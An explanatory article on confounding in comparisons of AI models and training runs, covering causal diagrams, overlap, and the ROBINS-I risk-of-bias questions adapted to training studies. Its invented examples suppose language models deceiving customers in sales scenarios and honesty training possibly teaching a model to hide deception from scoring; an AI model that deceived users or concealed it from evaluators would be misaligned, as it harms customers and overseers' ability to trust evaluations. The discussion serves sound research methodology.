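# Confounding in comparisons across AI models and training runs

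## When does a difference between two models show what caused it?

Confounding arises when the groups in a study differ in something besides the factor under study, and that other difference also affects the outcome. Comparisons between AI models are very prone to it because two models almost never differ in only one respect. A newer language model usually has more parameters than an older one, learned from different data and went through different safety training, and it often comes from another company. If it also refuses harmful requests more often, that observation alone doesn't show which of the differences between the models is responsible.

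### Training runs and recipes

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to predict the next piece of text. A training run is one execution of the process that sets the parameters. The first and largest stage, pretraining, adjusts them in small steps to improve the model's predictions on an enormous body of text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the loss is the average prediction error per token. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour. Developers show the model examples of good answers (instruction tuning), train it on judgements about which of two answers is better (preference training), or have it attempt tasks and reinforce the attempts that score well (reinforcement learning). In the examples below, safety training means post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

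*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk et al., 2026) uses "training recipe" for everything a developer controls in the training process. This includes the architecture, the data, the learning rate and the random seeds that set, for example, the parameters' starting values. Models that share central parts of their recipe form a family. Most families come from one developer and include models of several sizes.

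"Scale" can mean the number of parameters, the number of training tokens or the amount of computation, and a model can be larger than another by one of these measures but smaller by another. "Size" below always means the number of parameters.

### Describing, predicting, explaining

*Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) divides data analysis into description, prediction and counterfactual prediction, which includes causal inference. "Model A refuses more often than model B" is a descriptive claim, and "The developer's next model will probably refuse more often still" is a prediction. "Greater size makes models refuse more often" is a causal claim. It is about how the same model would have behaved had it been larger, which nobody has observed.

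Confounding needs to be removed only for the causal claim. A company choosing between A and B wants to know how often each model refuses with whatever safety training it has had, so it needs refusal rates that are not adjusted for that training.

As Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a researcher can predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs without understanding what drives it. Scaling laws, which are curves of this kind, forecast the final pretraining loss from model size and compute budget with reasonable accuracy, and laboratories use them to plan their runs. Hernán and colleagues give a medical example in which an earlier hospital stay helps predict death among patients with heart failure, though nobody would propose keeping these patients out of hospital to save them. Such forecasts work only as long as the practices behind the past runs continue.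 If refusal rises with size because developers give their larger models more safety training, a forecast from size will work until some developer stops doing so.

Researchers do not always state whether a claim is causal or descriptive. "Refusal scales with size" reads like a description, yet a paper may go on to recommend building larger models, which makes sense only if the claim is causal. Watson, Glass and Petito (2025) make the same complaint about their own field in *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*. Researchers there avoid the word "causal" but adjust for confounders, which would be pointless if their aim were not causal. A workable test is whether the conclusion implies what a developer should change.

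Causal claims are also harder to check than predictions. Anyone can score a prediction against the next model released. Hernán and colleagues argue that no comparable score exists for a causal estimate from observational data, because its validity depends on knowing the causal structure, which the data alone do not reveal.

### The effect of a change to the recipe

König and colleagues give the causal question an exact form. Let ψ be a training recipe, *a* a change to it and *y* an outcome such as the refusal rate. Write *y*(*a*) for the outcome with the change and *y*(∅) for the outcome without it. The effect of the change is then

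τ(*a*, *y*; ψ) = E[*y*(*a*) | ψ] − E[*y*(∅) | ψ].

The effect is the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it, with the rest of the recipe unchanged. The expectation, E, averages over the random variation that remains after a developer has fixed everything that can be fixed. The effect is specific to the recipe ψ, so doubling the parameters may have different effects under different recipes.

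In medicine, researchers can never see the same patient's outcome both with and without a drug. With training runs, they can in principle see both outcomes. Wankmüller (2022) points out in *Drawing Causal Inferences About Performance Effects in NLP* that a researcher can build the same system twice, change a single method and keep anything learned in one version from leaking into the other. The main obstacle is money. König and colleagues note that training a frontier language model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and developers make some design decisions at a scale where they can train the model only once.

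People compare models that already exist, which differ in many ways at once. Wankmüller likens this to giving treatment A to one person and treatment B to another who differs in relevant ways, then crediting A with whatever difference appears. If researchers instead randomly assigned each system in a sample to method A or method B, the choice of method would be unrelated to anything else about the system, and the difference between the two averages would estimate the average effect. But developers do not choose a model's size at random. Because doctors do not choose treatments at random either, medical reviewers have tools such as ROBINS-I for judging bias in studies without randomisation.

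### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Causal diagrams help researchers decide which differences between models to remove. For example, a diagram might have model size on the left, refusal rate on the right, and four other variables around them. Each arrow means "may cause".

In the causal diagram, arrows run from release date to both size and safety training, because later models tend to be larger and more often have safety training. Another arrow runs from safety training to refusal. Size and refusal will therefore rise together even if size has no effect on refusal. Release date is a confounder because it influences the outcome and is associated with the factor under study without being an effect of that factor. Safety training is a confounder for the same reason, and comparing only models with the same safety training removes the association this path creates.

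Differences in release date can confound comparisons between models. Newer model families need much less computation than older ones to reach a given benchmark score, but this alone doesn't show that their architectures are better. König and colleagues argue that the training data also changed over the same years, and that a range of evidence suggests developers increasingly tuned it towards the benchmark tasks.

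If larger models recognise more harmful requests as harmful, and therefore refuse more of them, recognition is a mediator, a step through which size affects refusal. A researcher who compares only models with equal recognition leaves out part of the effect they want to measure. Hernán and colleagues describe how this error, combined with some further bias, produced the "birthweight paradox". Smoking in pregnancy lowers birthweight. Among babies of low birthweight, those whose mothers smoked die less often than those whose mothers did not, so an analysis that adjusts for birthweight can make smoking look protective.

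Size and refusal both affect whether a model is published, so publication is a collider, a common effect of the two. Suppose a developer releases a model only if it is large or refuses reliably. Every small published model then refuses reliably, while some large ones do not. Anyone who studies only published models will find that larger models refuse less reliably on average, but this association comes from the selection. König and colleagues cite evidence of something similar on leaderboards, where some laboratories test many variants privately and publish the best score. A high published score is therefore more likely to come from a developer that had the resources for several attempts.

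Recognition, publication and safety training can all correlate with both size and refusal, so correlations do not reveal which of them to adjust for. That choice depends on the arrows in a causal diagram, which come from knowledge of how developers build and release models. Dyer (2025), in *Variable selection for causal inference, prediction, and descriptive research*, gives the usual rule, the backdoor criterion, which says that adjustment should block every route to the outcome that begins with an arrow *into* the presumed cause and should include nothing that the presumed cause affects. Dyer also reports a study of older adults in which abnormal heart tracings were associated with disability. The association disappeared after adjustment for factors chosen from a causal diagram, but remained when automatic stepwise selection chose the factors from the same data.

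The diagram's one weakness is that some developers may give a model more safety training *because* it is large. In that case, an arrow runs from size to safety training, which looks more like a mediator. For recipe effects, the definition by König and colleagues excludes the developer's reaction because it holds the rest of the recipe fixed. Someone who asks what will happen if the whole industry builds larger models may well want to include that reaction. That question is also legitimate but has a different answer, so researchers should state which of the two they are asking.

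Even a careful design can remove some confounders and leave others. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) examines whether models predict a sentence more easily when their training data contained more copies of it. The study runs the same sentence through two models of similar size, one from the OLMo-2 family and one from the Pythia family, and subtracts one loss from the other. This cancels the effects of the sentence's length, topic and fluency, to the extent that they affect both families' losses equally. It does not remove differences between the families, which split text into tokens differently. One family may also predict a given author's prose better for reasons unrelated to copying, such as the era of the texts in its training data. Because the copy counts vary mostly from book to book, a family's advantage on an author's prose can be mistaken for an effect of the copies.

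### What confounding is not

Two runs of the same recipe with different random seeds produce somewhat different models, so a gap between two single models may reflect only random variation. More runs reduce this variation but do not remove confounding. *Double Trouble* (2026) addresses both problems in comparing bilingual models with English-only ones. Unequal exposure to English could have produced a difference by itself, so the paper matched the number of English training steps in one comparison and the total number of steps in another. The remaining difference was larger than the variation among English-only models with different seeds. Significance tests on a benchmark often account for less than this. As Wankmüller explains, resampling the test questions accounts for the limited number of questions but not for how much the model would have changed with another training set.

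Confounding is distinct from poor measurement and failure to generalise, and it can invalidate a comparison that has neither of those faults. If a test counts every evasive answer as a refusal, a perfectly randomised experiment will give a sound estimate of the effect on evasiveness, but the result will be mislabelled as an effect on refusal. A finding fails to generalise if, for example, the effect is real in a model with one billion parameters but absent in one with a hundred billion. König and colleagues treat these faults as threats to separate types of validity and describe which types each research strategy puts at risk.

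### Eight models and a refusal rate

An invented example shows how much damage confounding can do with no noise in the data and no error in the measurement. Suppose that a model without safety training refuses 20% of harmful requests and a model with it refuses 60%, whatever its size. Size has no effect. There are eight models:

| | With safety training (refuses 60%) | Without safety training (refuses 20%) | Average refusal rate |
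|---|---|---|---|
| Small models | 1 | 3 | 30% |
| Large models | 3 | 1 | 50% |

The small models have an average refusal rate of (60 + 20 + 20 + 20) / 4 = 30%, and the large ones (60 + 60 + 60 + 20) / 4 = 50%. A chart of refusal against size would show a rise of 20 percentage points, all due to safety training. Safety training adds 40 points, and three quarters of the large models have it compared with one quarter of the small ones, so it creates a gap of 40 × (3/4 − 1/4) = 20 points. There would be no gap if safety training had no effect on refusal or were equally common in both groups.

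The large models among these eight do refuse more, and that pattern is useful for prediction. As long as developers keep to their habits, someone who knows only that the next model will be large will do better guessing a refusal rate of 50% than 30%. But enlarging a model will not make it refuse more.

Adjusting for safety training gives the right answer here. Small and large models both refuse 60% of the time with safety training and 20% without it, so the difference between sizes is zero within each group. Whether a comparison is confounded also depends on the question. Comparing models with and without safety training gives the correct difference of 40 percentage points even if we ignore size, because size does not affect refusal.

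### When the groups do not overlap

If instead every large model has safety training and no small model does, the averages become 20% for the small models and 60% for the large. The researcher can no longer adjust for safety training as before, because no large model matches a small one in whether it had safety training.

Algebra cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of safety training. Let *s* be the number of points that large size adds and *t* the number that safety training adds, and assume that the two simply sum. The small models put the starting level at 20, and the large models score 60, so 20 + *s* + *t* = 60 and *s* + *t* = 40. The true answer, *s* = 0 and *t* = 40, fits the data perfectly, but so do *s* = 40 and *t* = 0, and *s* = 60 and *t* = −20, in which safety training backfires. Testing a thousand more models of the same two kinds would make the estimates of 20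 and 60 more precise but would not help separate *s* from *t*. A statistical program may still report values for each, but the split will come from an assumption in the method.

Statisticians call the missing condition overlap, or positivity. It requires that, within every group of units that are alike on the confounders, each version of the factor under study has some chance of occurring. According to *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, observations without overlap cannot support valid causal inferences even when there is no confounding bias. It also distinguishes gaps that arise by chance from gaps that are built in. For example, a gap is due to chance if nobody happened to give a small model safety training. If instead every developer has a rule against releasing a large model without safety training, the gap is built in, and waiting for more releases will not fill it. A researcher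 can look for missing overlap by counting, as in the table, but no count can show that every confounder is on the list.

Real recipes have far more than two ingredients. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) show in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that adjusting for more factors makes it more plausible that no confounder is left, but also makes overlap harder to satisfy. Ten yes-or-no features of a recipe already allow 1,024 combinations. The proportions of different sources in the training data can alone run to thousands of numbers, as König and colleagues point out, and few training runs are fully documented.

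In the invented case, training a small model with the safety training would help a good deal. If it refuses 60% of harmful requests, safety training accounts for the whole gap between the groups. If it refuses 20%, safety training has no effect on the refusal rate of small models, and size adds 40 percentage points among models that have the training. Even then, it would take another run to find out how a large model behaves without safety training, because size might matter only in combination with the training.

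## What does ROBINS-I ask about confounding?

Medical researchers often cannot run the experiment that would distinguish between two explanations. For example, they are not allowed to assign people at random to smoke. Instead, they compare people who already differ in their treatments or habits, and anyone who reviews such studies must decide how much to trust each result. ROBINS-I ("Risk Of Bias In Non-randomized Studies – of Interventions") is a structured questionnaire for making that decision. An intervention is the treatment or policy whose effect a study estimates, and the comparator is the alternative, which may be another treatment or none.

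An international group of methodologists, including Jonathan Sterne, Julian Higgins and Miguel Hernán, developed ROBINS-I. Hernán also co-authored the division of data analysis into description, prediction and causal inference. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research, recommends ROBINS-I for reviews that include non-randomised studies. Assessors apply it to one numerical result at a time, because a study may report both a raw difference and an adjusted one, and their risk of bias can differ greatly.

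### The target trial

*ROBINS I detailed guidance* explains that randomly assigning enough people makes the groups similar in prognostic factors, which are characteristics that predict the outcome, such as the severity of a disease. This includes factors that nobody has observed. Assessors using ROBINS-I therefore describe the randomised trial that a study is in effect trying to imitate, which the developers call the target trial.

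*Assessing risk of bias in a non-randomized study* (Sterne, Hernán and colleagues, 2024), a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for reviewers, defines bias as the systematic difference between a study's result and the result of a flawless randomised trial that addresses the same question in the same group of participants, with both samples very large. The trial need not be ethical or feasible, so it could assign people at random to smoke cigarettes, or assign whole countries to ban smoking in public places.

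The definition leaves out chance, because both samples are very large, and failure to generalise, because the participants are the same. For example, one study of drugs for high blood pressure began with 1.6 million people and kept 15,540, less than 1%. It included only newly diagnosed patients who had started on one type of drug and then needed one of two others as well. This restriction limits which patients the result applies to, but it does not in itself bias the comparison between the two added drugs.

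To describe the trial, assessors must also say exactly what the intervention was. Sterne and colleagues point out in the handbook that researchers may write about "use" of a therapy when the corresponding trial would test the decision to prescribe it. Patients don't always take the drugs they are prescribed, so the effect of prescribing a drug can differ from the effect of taking it. Papers often leave the question vague, and assessors have to reconstruct it from the analysis. If they can't work out what the trial would have assigned, they have no true effect to compare the estimate with.

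### The 2016 version

*The Risk Of Bias In Non-randomized Studies* (Sterne, Hernán and colleagues, 2016) divides possible biases into seven domains: confounding, selection of participants, classification of interventions, deviations from the intended interventions, missing data, measurement of the outcome and selection of the reported result. For each domain, assessors answer factual questions, called signalling questions, and use the answers to judge bias.

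The confounding domain of ROBINS-I has eight questions. Question 1.1 is whether there is any potential for confounding. If there is none, assessors treat the study as equivalent to a randomised trial in this respect and skip the rest. Questions 1.2 and 1.3 cover whether patients switched treatments during the study, whether the analysis divided their time accordingly, and whether the reasons for switching also predicted the outcome. If switching raises no such problem, assessors use questions 1.4 to 1.6. These cover whether the researchers controlled for all the important confounders, whether they measured them well, and whether they adjusted for anything that the intervention could have affected. Questions 1.7 and 1.8 cover control and measurement when switching does matter. Assessors then judge the risk of bias to be low, moderate, serious or critical, or record "no information".

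### Preparing an assessment with version 2

The revision took several years, and its details have changed between drafts. The version described here is *The Risk Of Bias In Non-randomized Studies* (Sterne, Mathur and colleagues, 2025), dated 20 November 2025. The developers announced it as a "revised draft" ten days later on the tool's home page, *Welcome to the website for the ROBINS-I tool*.

Version 2 has six domains. Deviations from the intended intervention no longer have a separate domain, and assessors consider them under confounding. The other five domains cover errors that good control of confounding would not correct. For example, early studies of folic acid in pregnancy included only babies born alive. Folic acid makes a live birth more likely and certain birth defects make it less likely, so live birth is a collider, like the publication of a model in the earlier example. The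 selection domain covers the bias that results from including only live births.

Before they look at individual studies, assessors list the important confounding factors for the whole review. A confounder belongs on the list if it is strong enough to change the estimated effect by an amount that matters. Drawing up the list takes knowledge of the subject, such as a surgeon's knowledge of which patient features influence the choice of operation. Making the list in advance keeps assessors from accepting whichever factors the researchers happened to measure.

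For each study, assessors can add factors specific to its setting. They then record which variables the researchers used for each factor, whether the analysis controlled for them and how well they were measured. A factor needs no adjustment if the study included only people with the same value of it, or if there is evidence that it was unrelated to the choice of treatment. The lack of a statistically significant association is not enough evidence, because a small study can easily miss a real association.

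Assessors may also predict the direction of the bias. According to the rule that Sterne and colleagues give in version 2, a factor that raises the chances of both the treatment and the outcome biases the estimate upwards. For example, if older patients receive a treatment more often and the outcome is death, the treatment will look more deadly than it is unless the analysis adjusts for age. They label this example "downwards", which appears to be a slip.

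Three screening questions can end an assessment early:

- **B1:** Did the researchers make any attempt to control for confounding in this result?
- **B2:** If they did not, is the potential for confounding so great that the result deserves no further consideration?
- **B3:** Was the method of measuring the outcome inappropriate?

A "yes" or "probably yes" to B2 or B3 puts the result at critical risk of bias. An unadjusted result can therefore pass the screening only if assessors judge that confounding is unlikely to have distorted it badly. B3 applies, for example, when researchers measured the outcome so differently in the two groups that nobody can interpret the difference. It does not apply merely because the outcome is a proxy for something more important.

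### The four questions of Variant A

The confounding domain has two variants, and the choice between them depends on which effect the analysis estimates. Variant A is for the effect of being assigned to an intervention, whatever happens afterwards. Trial researchers call this the intention-to-treat effect, and only differences that existed at the start of the study can confound it.

| Question | Subject | When assessors answer it | Possible answers |
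|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Control of all important confounders | Always | Yes, probably yes, weak no, strong no, no information |
| 1.2 | Quality of the confounder measurements | After yes, probably yes or weak no to 1.1 | Yes, probably yes, weak no, strong no, no information |
| 1.3 | Adjustment for effects of the intervention | After yes, probably yes or weak no to 1.1 | Yes, probably yes, probably no, no, no information |
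| 1.4 | Evidence of serious uncontrolled confounding | Always | Yes, probably yes, probably no, no |

"Probably yes" counts the same as "yes" in the judgement, and "probably no" the same as "no". The "probably" options let assessors express some doubt without choosing "no information".

**Did the researchers control for every important factor that needed it?** They can stratify, which means comparing people who share a value of the confounder, as in the earlier comparison of models with the same safety training. They can also match similar people in pairs, use regression to estimate the contributions of several factors together, or weight some people more heavily than others to make the groups comparable.

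A weak no to question 1.1 means that the researchers controlled for most of the important factors and that the omissions probably left little confounding. If the sickest patients in a study were nearly always the oldest, adjusting for age would already remove much of the confounding by sickness. A strong no means that the researchers left out at least one important factor and that this probably changed the estimate materially. The assessor then skips the next two questions, because measuring the other factors well would not repair the omission. The 2016 form offers only "no" and "probably no" here, so it does not separate a minor omission from a serious one.

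**Did the researchers measure the confounders validly and reliably?** A valid measure captures the factor it stands for, and a reliable one has little random error. In the handbook, Sterne and colleagues give the example of a study comparing two blood-pressure drugs. The researchers know each patient's blood pressure from three months before treatment, but the doctors chose the drug based on a more recent reading, so adjusting for the older one removes only part of the confounding.

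An invented example shows how large the remainder can be. Suppose 1,000 patients take drug A and 1,000 take drug B, and the drugs have the same effect. Severe cases have a 20% risk of stroke and mild cases a 5% risk. Doctors prefer A for severe cases, so 800 of the patients on A are severe cases, compared with 200 of those on B. The medical records list one in five severe cases as mild and one in five mild cases as severe.

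| | Strokes with drug A | Strokes with drug B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 17.0% | 8.0% | 9.0 points |
| Recorded as severe | 19.1% | 12.5% | 6.6 points |
| Recorded as mild | 12.5% | 5.9% | 6.6 points |

The raw difference of 9 points is entirely due to confounding. Comparing patients with the same *recorded* severity should remove it, but 6.6 points remain. Among patients recorded as severe, 640 of the 680 on drug A really are severe, but only 160 of the 320 on drug B are. Adjusting for severity using records that are right 80% of the time therefore removes only about a quarter of the bias. A paper could truthfully report that it "adjusted for severity" and still be badly wrong, so control and measurement need separate questions. A weak no to question 1.2 means that the measurement error was probably not substantial, and a strong no means that it probably was.

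**Did the researchers adjust for anything that the intervention could have changed?** A "yes" to this question is worrying. Blood pressure before treatment is a confounder here, but if drug A prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, then blood pressure after treatment is a mediator. When a paper adjusts for blood pressure, assessors therefore need to know when it was measured. The question also covers adjustment for colliders.

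**Is there other evidence of serious uncontrolled confounding?** Uncontrolled confounding is confounding that the design and analysis failed to remove. It can come from factors that the researchers didn't measure, measured poorly, or measured well but left out of the analysis. The first three questions depend on a list of known factors, while question 1.4 lets assessors report confounding from outside the list. The 2016 form has no such question.

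A negative control is an additional analysis in which no association should appear. In the blood-pressure example, the researchers could count strokes in the year before treatment began, since a drug cannot cause strokes that happened before anyone took it. If the patients who later received drug A already had more strokes than the other group, by a similar margin as after treatment, the drug probably did not cause the difference. Finding no earlier difference is weaker evidence, because it counts only against confounders that would also have affected the earlier strokes. A factor that arose only when treatment began could still bias the main result.

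*Quantitative bias analysis in practice* describes another approach, in which the analyst tests how sensitive a study's conclusions are to the assumption of no unmeasured confounding. In a simple additive case, the bias equals the confounder's effect on the outcome multiplied by the difference in how common it is in the two groups. Suppose a study finds that stroke risk is 3 percentage points higher with drug A. An unmeasured factor that raises the risk by 15 percentage points could explain the whole difference if it were 20 percentage points more common among patients on A, since 15 × 0.20 = 3. Experts can then discuss whether such a factor is plausible.

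Assessors answer "no" to question 1.4 if a study used no negative controls and nothing else points to uncontrolled confounding. A "no" can therefore mean either that the researchers looked and found nothing or that they never looked. On its own, this rule favours researchers who don't test their own results. Another part of the tool partly offsets this, because a negative control that shows no sign of confounding can count as evidence that a missing adjustment was unnecessary.

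### From answers to a judgement

Version 2 includes an algorithm that proposes a judgement for each domain based on the answers in that domain. Assessors may override the proposed judgement if they justify doing so. Sterne and colleagues ask assessors to judge reasonably and transparently rather than follow the wording mechanically.

There are four possible judgements. Moderate risk means there is some concern about bias, though it is not clear that the risk is important. Serious risk means the study has important problems in the domain. Critical risk means the problems are so severe that reviewers should generally exclude the result when they combine the evidence.

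The most favourable judgement for confounding is "low risk of bias (except for concerns about uncontrolled confounding)", while the other domains have a plain "low". The qualification is there because, without randomisation, researchers can control well for every confounding factor they have listed but cannot show from the data that the list is complete. Version 2 allows an exception for the very rare cases in which there are no confounding factors, because what determined the treatment is known to be unrelated to anything that predicts the outcome.

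### When the intervention changes during the study

Variant B is for the per-protocol effect, the effect of following a treatment plan over time. Researchers must account for people who depart from the plan, since their reasons for departing can confound the result. Sterne and colleagues give the example of HIV treatment. Doctors decided when to start antiretroviral drugs partly by a patient's count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. A low count made treatment more likely and also predicted AIDS and death.

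Each new CD4 count is a confounder because it influences the next decision about treatment, but it is also a mediator because earlier treatment raises it. An ordinary regression that adjusts for the count therefore removes part of the treatment's benefit, and one that doesn't adjust for it leaves the confounding in place. Statisticians have developed g-methods for this situation. One of them excludes people's data from the point when they leave their treatment plan, and gives extra weight to those who stayed on it although their condition made leaving likely, so that they represent similar people who left.

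In Variant B, assessors therefore first consider whether the method of analysis can handle confounding that changes over time. If it can, they then consider whether the researchers controlled for all the important factors, both at the start and later, and how well the researchers measured those factors. If the method is unsuitable or unknown, assessors check whether the researchers adjusted for variables measured after the intervention began. The last question again concerns negative controls and other signs of uncontrolled confounding.

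### Agreement and misuse

Two careful people can answer these questions differently. Saadi, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Real‐world evaluation of interconsensus agreement of risk of bias tools*, measured how often review teams agreed when using the 2016 version. They searched 903 systematic reviews and found 171 studies that at least two teams had assessed for the same outcome. The teams reached the same judgement on confounding in 60.5% of cases and the same overall judgement in 63.0%.

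Some of that agreement would occur by chance. A statistic called kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement above chance as a fraction of the maximum possible above chance, so 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.396 for confounding, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 35% of cases. This kappa counts a disagreement between "low" and "moderate" as heavily as one between "low" and "critical", so it does not show how far apart the teams were. However, two reviewers had probably already discussed each published judgement, which should have made it more stable than one person's opinion.

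The assessments are also slow. Saadi and colleagues cite research in which a single assessment took as long as seven hours at first and three hours after practice, with up to 40 minutes of discussion to settle disagreements. Another study they cite found that assessors agreed more after receiving training and guidance tailored to their review.

Many reviewers skip steps that the ROBINS-I judgements depend on. In *The application of ROBINS-I guidance in systematic reviews of non-randomised studies*, Iheozor-Ejiofor, Savović and colleagues (2025) examined 492 reviews from the second half of 2022, all of which used the 2016 version. Only one review met all ten of their criteria. Five reported a target trial, and 99 (20%) listed the important confounders. Among the 476 reviews that reported any ROBINS-I results, 11% gave reasons for their judgements and 3% gave their answers to the signalling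 questions. Savović and Higgins, who worked on this study, also helped develop ROBINS-I.

These figures cover only what reviewers reported, and some reviewers may have specified a target trial without mentioning it. But readers cannot check a judgement of "moderate" unless they know which confounders the reviewers considered. This also applies to any adaptation of the tool, including one for training runs.

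According to Cochrane's *Version 2 of the ROBINS-I tool to assess risk of bias* (2025), version 2 should produce more reliable assessments. The new algorithms may help, because two assessors who give the same answers now start from the same proposed judgement. They can still disagree about the answers, especially about whether an omission deserves a weak no or a strong no. *How School‐Based Interventions Shape the Developing Brain during 3‐12 Years*, a review that used version 2, reports a kappa of 0.857 between two trained assessors. That is much higher than the figures for the 2016 version, but the assessors applied the tool to only two studies.

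## How do the ROBINS-I questions apply to training runs?

Sterne and colleagues wrote ROBINS-I for studies of people's health. Applying it to training runs is a proposal, and the adapted questions would need their own tests of whether assessors agree on the answers. In *The Illusion of Replacement*, a review of whether language models can replace specialised machine-learning models, Rezaee (2026) doubts that clinical instruments carry over at all, because they presuppose a study of a treatment's effect. Rezaee names two other clinical tools in making this objection.

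The adapted ROBINS-I questions are suitable only for causal claims. If someone claims that a change to the training recipe altered a model's behaviour, the change is the treatment, and the recipe effect defined by König and colleagues is a treatment effect. A leaderboard ranks finished models and involves no treatment, so the questions don't apply to it.

Suppose researchers test the claim that having more parameters makes language models deceive users more often. They compare published models by having each play a sales assistant in 500 scenarios. The outcome is the share of scenarios in which the model tells the customer something that contradicts the product facts in its prompt. All results given below for this claim are invented.

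### The target experiment

König and colleagues describe an ideal experiment in which researchers train many models with and without a change and compare the average outcomes. This experiment corresponds to the target trial in ROBINS-I, with training runs in place of patients. Assessors need to specify the runs, the change, the comparator and the outcome.

For the deception claim, a study could include every training run for a general-purpose assistant that developers planned in a given year. It can't be limited to published runs, because publication happens after the run and may depend on the result. Researchers in a medical trial likewise follow everyone they enrol, including those who do badly.

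Describing the change as 70 billion parameters instead of 7 billion is still incomplete, because it leaves open whether the two runs use equal tokens or equal compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so the larger run uses about ten times the compute if both runs get the same number of tokens. If compute is held equal instead, the larger run gets about a tenth of the tokens, and the experiment tests the effect of trading tokens for parameters. Both experiments make sense, but they could easily give different answers.

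Some settings should change with model size. König and colleagues note that the best learning rate usually falls as models grow. A rate that suits the small model would therefore handicap the large one, so the experiment needs a scaling recipe, a rule for how such settings change with size.

The choice of comparator matters as much as the change being tested. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, 2026) reviews 2,289 studies of routing, which means deciding which part of a network, which model or which software agent should handle an input. Across 20 families of methods, those whose papers more often claimed better quality tended to claim reduced computation less often (rank correlation −0.54). Mai and colleagues attribute much of this apparent trade-off to the choice of comparators. Papers on skipping layers compare their method with a full model that skips nothing,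 which guarantees a reduction in computation. Papers on blending several parts of a network compare theirs with models that have the same number of parameters but use only some of them at a time. Among studies from named journals and conferences, the correlation was only −0.13.

In the deception experiment, the comparator is a 7-billion-parameter run with the same scaling recipe and post-training. The researchers measure the outcome after post-training, using the same scenarios and scoring for every model.

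### A list of confounding factors

As in a medical review, assessors should list the important confounders in advance. In the table below, "upward" means that failing to control for a factor makes size seem to increase deception more than it does, and "downward" means the opposite.

| Factor | How to measure it | Possible bias in the estimated effect of size on deception |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Total number, and number used for each token | None, because this is the change under study; a possible confounder in claims about other factors |
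| Training tokens | Developer's count, including repeated passes over the same text | Upward if larger models train on more tokens and longer training increases deception |
| Data mix | Share of tokens from each source | Upward if larger models see more text in which lying succeeds |
| Exposure to the test task | Search of all training data for similar scenarios | Downward if developers train larger models on similar tests of honesty |
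| Architecture and tokenizer | Published code and configuration files | Unpredictable |
| Hyperparameter tuning | Number and size of trial runs before the final one | Downward if large runs get less tuning and poor tuning leaves a model less able to deceive |
| Post-training | Method, amount and content of each stage | Downward if larger models get more honesty training |
| Developer | Name of the organisation | Unpredictable |
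| Release date | Start date of the run if known, otherwise date of release | Upward if newer models are larger and newer training methods increase deception |
| Descent or distillation | Records of parent models and of training data written by other models | Downward if small models copy deceptive habits from large ones |

Hyperparameters are settings such as the learning rate, which developers often choose by trying several values. Distillation means training one model to reproduce another's outputs.

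König and colleagues give reasons to treat release date and data mix as confounders in comparisons of benchmark scores. The table's other rows, and all of its directions of bias, are hypotheses based on how developers build models. Many of the biases could go the other way. For example, honesty training might teach a model to hide its deception better, and the scoring might miss it.

A model's developer and release date are proxies for practices that affect its behavior but that outsiders can't see, such as the content of the post-training data. Researchers who had a complete record of those practices wouldn't need to adjust for developer or date. When no such record is available, comparing models from the same developer and year is a reasonable substitute, though a developer may still use different practices for its large and small models.

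Adjusting for a model's release date can also introduce bias if the date is partly an effect of the outcome, as when a developer delays a model because it deceived testers. Adjusting for the training run's start date is safer because that date comes before any result.

### The four questions

The questions below adapt Variant A, which covers the effect of starting an intervention regardless of what happens later. Each example comes from a different invented study of the deception claim.

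| | Question for training runs | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Apart from the change under study, did the researchers control for every important difference between the runs that could affect the outcome? | They compared 12 models from four developers and adjusted for tokens and release date, but not for post-training. | Strong no |
| 1.2 | Did they measure those differences validly and reliably? | They adjusted for post-training, but recorded it only as present or absent. | Strong no |
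| 1.3 | Did they adjust for anything that the change could have altered? | They compared only models with similar benchmark scores. | Yes |
| 1.4 | Did negative controls, sensitivity analyses or other evidence suggest serious uncontrolled confounding? | Models of equal size from two developers differed as much as large and small models did. | Yes |

A "weak no" to question 1.1 would suit a comparison of large and small models from one family that had the same data and post-training but slightly different batch sizes (the amount of text processed in each training step). The assessor would have to argue that this difference probably matters little. Answering "yes" for a comparison across developers would require much fuller documentation than most developers publish.

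Question 1.2 is hard to answer well for post-training. One developer may train a model on a few thousand examples of good answers, while another runs months of reinforcement learning. A variable that records both as "present" leaves most of the difference uncontrolled.

Researchers who don't know a model's data mix, meaning each domain's share of the training data, sometimes use a stand-in. König and colleagues mention the model's loss on text from each domain. In a study of model size, adjusting for this loss also creates a problem under question 1.3. Larger models usually have lower loss on most kinds of text, so the loss is partly an effect of size, and adjusting for it may remove some of the effect under study.

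For question 1.4, a useful negative control is a comparison between models of the same size, where size cannot explain a difference. Suppose developer A's large model deceives in 18% of scenarios and developer B's small model deceives in 10%. If A's small model deceives in 17%, then A and B differ by 7 percentage points at the same size, so size may account for only 1 of the original 8 points.

Another negative control tests whether two models had the same training data. Researchers can question both models about arbitrary facts, such as sports results, from after the data's supposed cutoff date. If both models were trained on the same data and it ended by that date, neither should do better than guessing, whatever its size. If the large model reliably gives the correct results, its training data included later material. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the data could still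 differ in other ways.

A version of question 1.4 for training runs could add the answer "not examined", because a "no" can also mean that nobody looked for uncontrolled confounding.

### Adjusting for capability

Question 1.3 is particularly important in AI safety because researchers may be tempted to adjust for general capability, which differs between large and small models and may well affect deception. Model size is one of the causes of capability. If larger models deceive more *because* they are better at planning and at guessing what a customer believes, capability is a mediator rather than a confounder.

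Suppose small models score 40 on a capability test and large ones score 60, and a model's deception rate is always a quarter of its score. Small models then deceive in 10% of scenarios and large models in 15%, so the effect of size is 5 percentage points. But models with the same score deceive at the same rate, whatever their size. Someone who adjusts for capability would therefore conclude that size does not increase deception, even though a developer who builds a larger model with the same recipe will get one that deceives more often.

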